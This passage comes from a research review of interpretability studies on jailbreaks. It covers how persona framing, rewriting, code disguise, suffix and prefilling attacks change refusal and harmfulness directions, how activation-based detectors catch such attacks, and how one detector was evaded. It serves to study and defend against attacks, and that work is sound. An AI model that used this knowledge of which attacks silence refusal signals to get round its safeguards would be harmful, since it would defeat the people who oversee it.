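Differences between models can explain some of the results, since MPT 7B behaves unlike the others, but not all of them, because both teams tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The kind of attack probably explains more. *HARC* found that, within a single model, persona framing lowered refusal but not harmfulness, rewriting lowered harmfulness, and code disguise lowered both.

To separate these explanations fully, researchers would need to run the same jailbreaks through several models and measure both directions at both tokens. They would also need to compare successful attempts with failed ones of the same kind, because a change that occurs in every attempt could otherwise look like the cause of success.

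### One mechanism or several?

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared ordinary chat models' activations with the refusal direction under six attacks, including an adversarial suffix, automated rewriting and fixed templates. All six lowered the activations' average cosine with the direction, by up to 83%. These averages include many failed attempts (in Llama-3-8B, the most effective attack succeeded on only 23% of requests), so they don't show how low the cosine must be for an attempt to succeed.

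The researchers also trained models to refuse in several independent ways. In each of ten rounds, they found a direction that controlled refusal, removed it and all earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. In the trained Llama-3-8B, five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful prompts. The adversarial suffix lowered activation along all five by 10 to 15%. Rewriting and another automated search for prompts lowered it by 53 to 58% along the first two and by 25 to 45% along the other three.

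The training was designed to create these five directions, so the figures don't mean that an ordinary model has five of them. The figures also describe attacks that almost always failed. On average, the six attacks succeeded 10.9% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 0.5% of the time after training. Coalson and Hong say the success rate fell because no attack suppresses all the directions at once. But every attack did weaken all five, so the explanation must be that enough of the signal remained. Even after the researchers ablated all ten directions, the trained model refused 99% of harmful requests, so its refusals must also depend on something those directions don't capture.

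In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) argue more directly against a universal mechanism. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran them on five models. They then trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether each attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks that could also detect non-linear patterns. On the kinds of attack used in training, the best versions of the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% of the time for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

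The researchers next trained the probes on all but one attack method and tested them on the one left out. The linear probes' average accuracy now ranged from roughly 41% in Qwen2.5-7B to 79% in Ministral-8B, and their accuracy on individual attacks was often below chance. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

The low accuracy may instead reflect large differences in how often attack methods work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%. A probe can do well in training by recognising the method and learning its success rate, but this doesn't help with a new method. Accuracy can also easily fall below chance. If an unfamiliar attack works on 90% of requests and the probe predicts failure every time, its accuracy is 10%, even if it gives the successful attempts slightly higher scores than the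 failed ones. The tests used 300 prompts for each method left out of training, the same as the number of requests, which suggests that the researchers did not balance successes and failures. Measuring how well the probes ranked successful attempts above failed ones would have avoided this problem.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models, changing the activations until a probe predicted success or failure. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0% of plain harmful requests on average.

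| Probe used for steering | Compliance when steered towards success | Compliance when steered towards failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| Small transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |

The researchers infer that models represent the features behind successful jailbreaks non-linearly. The results for the network with one hidden layer support this, but the transformer probe, which is also non-linear, raised compliance less than the linear probe did. Linear steering added the same vector everywhere, while the non-linear methods recalculated the change for each activation over several steps. That extra flexibility may explain some of the one-hidden-layer network's advantage. The non-linear probes also didn't transfer consistently better to new attacks.

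These findings are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues. Attacks may take different routes through the prompt but still weaken some of the same signals. A vector that strengthens those signals again would then stop many attacks, while a probe that relies on features of particular attacks would fail on new ones. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there could be universal features their probes did not detect.

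### Safety features that a jailbreak silences

A low projection onto the refusal direction shows that the refusal signal is weak, but not why. Swain and Dutta looked for features that should respond to a harmful request but stay inactive during a jailbreak. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a feed-forward step's output from its input. About 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any prompt. Most of these are irrelevant to the prompt, but some would be active if other features weren't inhibiting them.

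The method begins with features that are more active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The researchers ablated 50 such features in each of five models, one at a time, and recorded the share of refusals that turned into compliance. They call this share the feature's safety criticality. Between 78% and 100% of the features, depending on the model, changed at least one refusal. They then scored each of those features:

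drive = e · r

suppression = sum of |w| × a over all active features that inhibit it

score = z(drive) × z(suppression) × criticality

Here r is the residual stream averaged over the prompt, and e is the vector that determines what activates the feature. For each inhibiting feature, a is its activation and w is the strength of its influence. The z-scores give drive and suppression in standard deviations above or below the average for the scored features.

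A feature can score high even if its drive and suppression are both below average, because two negative z-scores multiply to a positive number. So Swain and Dutta aren't quite right that the score is high only if all three parts are high. For example, a feature one standard deviation below average in drive and two below in suppression, with a criticality of 0.5, scores (−1) × (−2) × 0.5 = 1. A feature with the same criticality that is equally far above average on both would get the same score.

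The researchers used an automated attack that rewrites a refused request, for example as fiction, until the model complies. They compared ten features in each of three models before and after the rewriting. Afterward, 20 of the 30 features were less active, and suppression had risen for 19 of those 20. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, where one feature's activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9 and the suppression acting on it quadrupled. In Qwen3-8B, one feature's activation fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while its suppression rose by a factor of 3.3. The other ten features became more active, including the one with the highest criticality in Gemma-3-4B. Ablating that feature had turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance, so a jailbreak can succeed even when a feature that refusal often depends on becomes more active.

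Prompt length could account for some of the falls, because the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens of a prompt. If a feature is active on ten tokens of a 20-token request, and equally active on the same ten in a 100-token rewrite, its average falls by 80% although nothing has suppressed it. Added fiction would also bring in more of the story-related features that count towards suppression. Comparing successful rewrites with failed ones of the same length would help to rule this out.

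A second experiment avoids the problem by keeping the prompt the same. The researchers took prompts that the model had refused and amplified the inhibiting features to eight times their normal strength. This lowered the safety feature's activation by an average of 42% and turned 29% of refusals into compliance. Amplifying random features from the same layers by the same factor lowered the activation by 6% and changed 5% of refusals. So this kind of inhibition can cause compliance, at least when it is much stronger than normal.

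The researchers also tried the reverse intervention on jailbroken prompts. They weakened the inhibiting features or restored the safety feature to its earlier activation, but the model rarely refused again. They conclude that refusal depends on many features together. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much of the jailbreak's success comes from silencing these features. Restoring several features at once would be a more informative test.

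### Can these signals detect a jailbreak?

If a model still represents a jailbroken request as harmful, a detector can use that representation even when the model does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard. It classifies a request as harmful or harmless according to whether the activation at the request's last token is more like those from earlier harmful requests or earlier harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard was 75% accurate with Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

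Persuasion was an especially favourable case for Latent Guard. Zhao and colleagues describe the two detectors as comparable across the different kinds of jailbreak, with Latent Guard better in some cases. The result is still evidence about what jailbreaks change, because Latent Guard could not have caught three quarters of these prompts if persuasion had removed the representation of harm from the activations. The quarter it missed may be prompts where the representation did weaken, or they may be detector errors.

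Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use measurements from every layer. Their detector, HERALD, computes a separate harmfulness direction for each layer:

v ∝ S⁻¹ × (average on harmful prompts − average on safe prompts)

S measures how much activations vary among prompts with the same label, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. HERALD then computes the cosine similarity between each layer's direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values for harmful prompts were near zero in roughly the first eight layers and then rose steadily, while those for safe prompts showed no consistent rise. A small classifier then classifies the prompt using seven numbers that summarise how the similarity changes across layers, such as its final value, its total rise and the layer at which it first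 passes a threshold.

Jailbreak prompts produced an early and fairly steady rise across layers, which suggests that information about harm can remain at the end of the prompt even when the refusal signal there is weak. However, the directions could also be responding to the style of a jailbreak. Some rise is expected anyway, because each direction is chosen to separate the labels and later layers usually allow better separation. The test prompts were also not limited to jailbreaks that had worked on the model.

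Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one dataset and tested it on several others. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2-7B, while the best of four separate guard models scored 96.9. They write that HERALD beat every guard model with all four language models, but in their detailed results it did so only with OLMo2-7B. With Llama, Mistral and Qwen, it scored 95.8, 94.3 and 92.1. On two collections of more ordinary harmful content, the best version of HERALD trailed the best guard by about four and eight points, although they put the gap at two to four.

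Latent Guard and HERALD try to detect harmful requests, while the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained had to predict whether an attack would succeed. Detecting harmful requests may carry over to new attacks more easily, because the request is still harmful however an attacker presents it. But good results on existing attacks can be misleading. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) showed that the detector JBShield no longer performed strongly when attackers targeted it.

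## What do the activations show once a jailbroken model starts to answer?

A model that treats a disguised request as harmless might still detect the harm in its own answer, because it can attend to what it has already written. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues compared activations on the prompt and the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With jailbreaks that used persona framing and rewriting, the harmfulness and refusal signals were both strong while the model was giving a harmful answer. It is less clear whether those signals could still have stopped the model.

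### Directions taken from the answer

Chua and colleagues took their prompt-side directions from the same tokens as Zhao and colleagues. Matching directions for the answer require examples of harmful answers, which the models normally refuse to write, so the researchers obtained some by ablating the refusal direction. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. This gives a mean H for harmful answers, R for refusals and B for harmless answers to harmless requests:

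harmfulness direction = (H − B) / ‖H − B‖

refusal direction = (R − H) / ‖R − H‖

The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of response to harmful requests, so most differences in topic should cancel out. The harmfulness direction doesn't control for topic in this way, so it could partly track subject matter. In the paper's examples, the harmful answer is about a weapon and the harmless one is about books on Roman history.

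The two directions also overlap, with a cosine at layer 27 of 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The average harmful answer therefore lies further along the refusal direction than the average harmless answer, by that cosine times the distance between the two averages. So harmful answers show some refusal signal relative to harmless ones even when they contain no refusal. Actual refusals lie even further along the refusal direction.

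In Llama, the prompt-side and response-side directions for harmfulness and refusal all overlap heavily at layer 12. By layer 27, harmfulness and refusal have largely separated, but the two harmfulness directions still resemble each other, as do the two refusal directions. In Qwen, the response-side harmfulness and refusal directions become more similar with depth, from a cosine of 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27, so the two response-side measurements are not very independent. Qwen's prompt-side and response-side directions for the same concept are only loosely related, with cosines of about 0.3 at layer 27.

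### Three attacks before and after the answer begins

The table summarises the results for successful jailbreaks at layer 27 of Llama.

| Attack | Harmfulness on the prompt | Refusal on the prompt | Harmfulness on the answer | Refusal on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | High | High | High | High |
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | High | High |
| Rewriting | Negative | Active | High | High |
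| Code disguise | Near the level of harmless prompts | Near the level of harmless prompts | Moderate | Weak |

Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but their results show an exception for rewriting. It activates the refusal direction and suppresses harmfulness instead, so some refusal signal at the end of the prompt was not enough to make the model refuse. The harmfulness values are negative in nearly all layers and among the most negative in the first few, where the model has done little processing. This suggests that they partly reflect the milder wording of the rewritten requests.

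The attacks divide less clearly in Qwen, where persona framing and rewriting each left moderate to high values on both prompt-side directions. Code disguise again gave values much like those of a harmless prompt.

In the answers, the researchers measured the signal for each kind of input at the token where it peaked. Picking the highest of many noisy values makes a signal look stronger than it typically is. This may explain why Llama's refusal signal for code disguise is weakly positive in the main comparison but negative in the late layers of a separate layer-by-layer analysis.

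During the response, activations for persona-framing and rewriting jailbreaks cluster with those for what Chua and colleagues call standard harmful continuations. If these continuations are the answers they obtained by ablation, the match is unsurprising, because all three groups contain openly harmful text. Answers in disguised code differ in both their text and their activations. The activations during the response could therefore mostly reflect the words the model has just written. Such a signal would still be useful for detecting harm, but it would not amount to a judgement that the model should stop.

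### Does the refusal signal come too late?

Chua and colleagues argue that the refusal signal in these answers comes "too late to redirect the generation trajectory". They draw on earlier work showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. But their results don't establish the timing, because they report how the signals vary across layers, not at which token they peak. Nor did they strengthen the signal at different points in an answer to see when it stops having an effect.

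Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a test in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They gave models the beginning of a harmful answer and checked whether the models would stop. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four benchmarks. The researchers then interrupted the answer with the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. With these tokens inserted, most of the well-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time, however long the harmful text was.

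A model can therefore still refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. However, the inserted tokens recreate the position where the model was trained to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that it could stop mid-sentence without them. When a model keeps answering, this may be less because it is too late to refuse than because it rarely learned to start a refusal anywhere else.

The same researchers trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless conversations. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on the inserted template tokens but consistently less accurate on the last token the model had written. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two classes became harder to separate on that last token as the answer grew longer. These results are in some tension with the strong signals in *HARC*, but the methods differ. A probe that reads one token at a time uses less information than an average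 over 32 tokens or a peak.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separates the two signals causally. It studies an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, in a Qwen model and a Phi model. Under the attack, the models refused at most 4% of the time. Two interventions, one of which restored the model's refusal state, raised the refusal rate to between 24% and 78% and reduced harmful content. Adding the harmfulness direction did not selectively restore refusal at any of the four layers and three strengths tested. In this attack, the model seems to lack the state that starts a refusal more than it lacks a representation of harm. If so, the refusal signal that *HARC* finds in harmful answers is probably different from that state.

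A model's output can also reveal a reaction to harmful text. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, paused models during an answer and measured how likely they were to add a disclaimer calling the text so far illegal and unethical. In Qwen2.5-7B, this probability separated harmful from harmless answers better during the answer than at its end, and best immediately after harmful content. The researchers infer that the model remains aware of the harm but suppresses this awareness to keep its text fluent. But they measured only word probabilities, which could be high just because disclaimers often follow such text.

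Diffusion language models fill in all the positions of an answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so researchers can read activations at those positions before the answer's own words can influence them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a classifier reading these empty positions tracks harmfulness more than it tracks an upcoming refusal. It still gave high scores to some refusals of harmless requests, so it probably picks up both. Since nothing has been written yet, the signal must come from the prompt, so it is poor evidence about what a model detects in its own answer.

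### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models so that harmful inputs would activate both directions. For a harmful prompt, one part of the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r)

h is the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the activation at the end of the request, and r is the cosine between the refusal direction and the activation in the template. If h is 0.6 and r is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training pushes r up. A matching penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. For harmless inputs, a positive value of either cosine adds a penalty. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its usual behaviour on harmless ones.

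The table shows results before and after training. Another language model graded each answer to an attack from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and the attack score is (average grade − 1) / 4. It measures how harmful the answers were on average, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
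| Attack score, rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Attack score, persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Attack score, nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Attack score, code disguise | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average attack score | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Average capability score | 0.668 | 0.670 | 0.714 | 0.717 |

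The average attack score fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. Neither model lost general capability, and both made fewer needless refusals on XSTest. On a second test of needless refusals, the rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama and fell in Qwen. The side effects were larger in bigger models. In Qwen2.5-72B, needless refusals on the second test rose from 2.7% to 14.8%, although Chua and colleagues describe the rate of needless refusals at this scale as close to the original level.

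These results are consistent with the idea that jailbreaks exploit a gap between harmfulness and refusal, but much of the improvement did not require the penalties on the two directions. In tests with three of the attacks, training Llama without those penalties, using refusal examples and the term that preserves normal behaviour, lowered its average score from 0.492 to 0.233. The full method lowered it to 0.120. The simpler training therefore achieved about 70% of the full reduction in Llama, and about half in Qwen.

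The experiment provides even less evidence about signals during the answer. Adding the response-side penalty to the prompt-side one left Llama's average attack score at 0.120 and raised Qwen's from 0.147 to 0.173. It did reduce needless refusals on XSTest, from 3.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 5.7% to 2.6% in Qwen.

The penalty itself also doesn't make refusal depend on harmfulness. Each of its two terms involves only one direction, so training can satisfy both by strengthening the two signals separately. The prompt-side directions did move closer together in the layers that Chua and colleagues targeted, which is some evidence of a link. Persona framing would have been the most natural test, because it suppresses only refusal and leaves harmfulness high, but they did not use it as an attack when scoring the trained models.

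Results improved least on code-disguised prompts. The researchers explain that training can only amplify a signal that is already present, and these prompts barely activate either direction.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

*HARC* fits a broader idea that jailbroken models often recognise harm but fail to act on it. Liu, He and colleagues call this a recognition–enforcement gap in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper. They trained small non-linear probes at every layer of seven Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Rewording or reframing harmful prompts reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of middle-layer probes by only 6%. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a jailbreak benchmark.

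The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, so the gap they measure is between those activations and the model's behaviour. The study doesn't show what the activations represent while the model is answering.

The word "recognition" may also be too strong. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 prompts describing explicit images and 1,000 describing scenes at home. The two sets were matched in structure but still differed in vocabulary, and the probes in Qwen3-4B already worked well after the first layer. A probe that detects explicit or alarming words would keep working when an attacker puts the same words in a fictional scenario. The researchers say that their probes find information that correlates with harmful prompts but that the model may not use.

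They place the failure to act in the last layers because, in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between activations for an original harmful prompt and its reframed version dropped below 0.6 after layer 25. They interpret this as the point where the model overrides refusal. But the last layers prepare the next token, so if one prompt leads to "I cannot" and the other to "Sure", the activations have to diverge there, whichever layers determined whether the model would refuse.

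### What delays the refusal?

Some jailbroken models begin to comply and then refuse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the name of a weapon and asked the model to spell out the name, then explain how to make the weapon. The model wrote the name and a sentence of general information, then declined to go into detail.

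To find out why, the researchers represented the model's feed-forward computations with transcoder features and traced which features contributed to each token. Separate groups of features each promoted a piece of the word, and the pieces came together only in the output. The researchers found no sign that the model had represented the weapon before naming it. The model had about a 10% chance of misspelling the ending, which fits this account.

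Writing the name did not trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests became active on the word, but only at about 30% and 10% of the levels they reached when a user asked the question directly. The next few tokens came mainly from copying and grammar. Features for *making* the weapon reached roughly 80% of their usual level only after the model had restated the request in its own words.

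The researchers suggest that the model had not combined the weapon with the instruction to make one. To test this, they activated a "making" feature on the weapon's name, at ten times the strength it later reached, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%. The intervention was much stronger than anything in the normal run, but the difference in effect between the two kinds of feature supports the explanation.

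By the time the harmful-request features were active, the model was in the middle of a sentence and had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. Once it had begun to list specifics, it almost always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. Features that mark a new sentence then combined with the harmful-request features to produce "However", and the refusal followed.

When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly still refused, but without the "However". When they also let the attention patterns change, the model kept complying. The start of a new sentence therefore seems to enable the refusal largely by changing what the model attends to, a step the tracing method cannot follow.

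This is one prompt in one model, but other work supports the role of sentence boundaries. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found that refusals in several open models tend to come after a sentence ends, and that amplifying neurons associated with sentence endings can make them come earlier.

The pressure to finish a sentence can also prolong a refusal. In a follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Lindsey used a more obvious disguise, which made the model refuse even when the user asked how to *detect* the weapon. Its answer wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. Once it had begun to refuse, the model apparently filled in a typical reason. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the model described the user's question correctly in the same sentence. They could not trace why the model had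 begun to refuse.

However, grammar does not always keep a model refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fine-tuned on harmful data could start with a strong preference for refusing and still produce harmful content. A refusal signal at the first token therefore does not reliably predict the rest of the answer.

"Too late" has a more specific meaning in Anthropic's trace than in *HARC*. The model represented the harm after it had started a sentence that it tended to finish, and it refused at the next opportunity. In the answers that *HARC* covers, a similar signal does not lead to a refusal, possibly because persona framing and rewriting continue to favour compliance after the first sentence.

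### After a harmless banned word

No published study appears to have measured a model's activations after it says a harmless word that it was told to avoid. Rana measured them only up to the last token before the answer. Candussio and colleagues counted forbidden words in the finished descriptions, and *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* leaves out answers that broke a ban. We therefore do not know whether a model told not to say "Paris" represents its mistake once it has written the word.

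Research on grammar offers a loose comparison. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) searched six models for features dedicated to broken grammatical rules. Very few of the 13 kinds of error met all three of the study's criteria, and no feature covered every kind. This makes a general "rule broken" signal look less likely, but a model learns grammar from text, whereas a word ban is an instruction it has just read. The words "fail" and "damn", which Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude's activations under a "don't think" instruction, suggest that such a signal could exist, although Claude had not said the forbidden word.

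Banned words would allow a cleaner test than jailbreaks do. Experimenters could reuse the banned, required and neutral-mention prompts from the experiment proposed earlier and put the same sentence containing "Paris" in the model's answer to each. Because the answers would be identical, any difference in the activations after "Paris" would have to come from the prompts. Subtracting the difference already present just before the word would isolate the effect of saying it. Repeating the procedure with "Rome" would show whether the effect is specific to the banned word.

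The sentence needs to continue past the banned word, because one-word answers like those in Rana's experiment leave almost nothing to measure afterwards. Experimenters should also examine answers in which the model produces the banned word itself, since an inserted word may affect the model differently.
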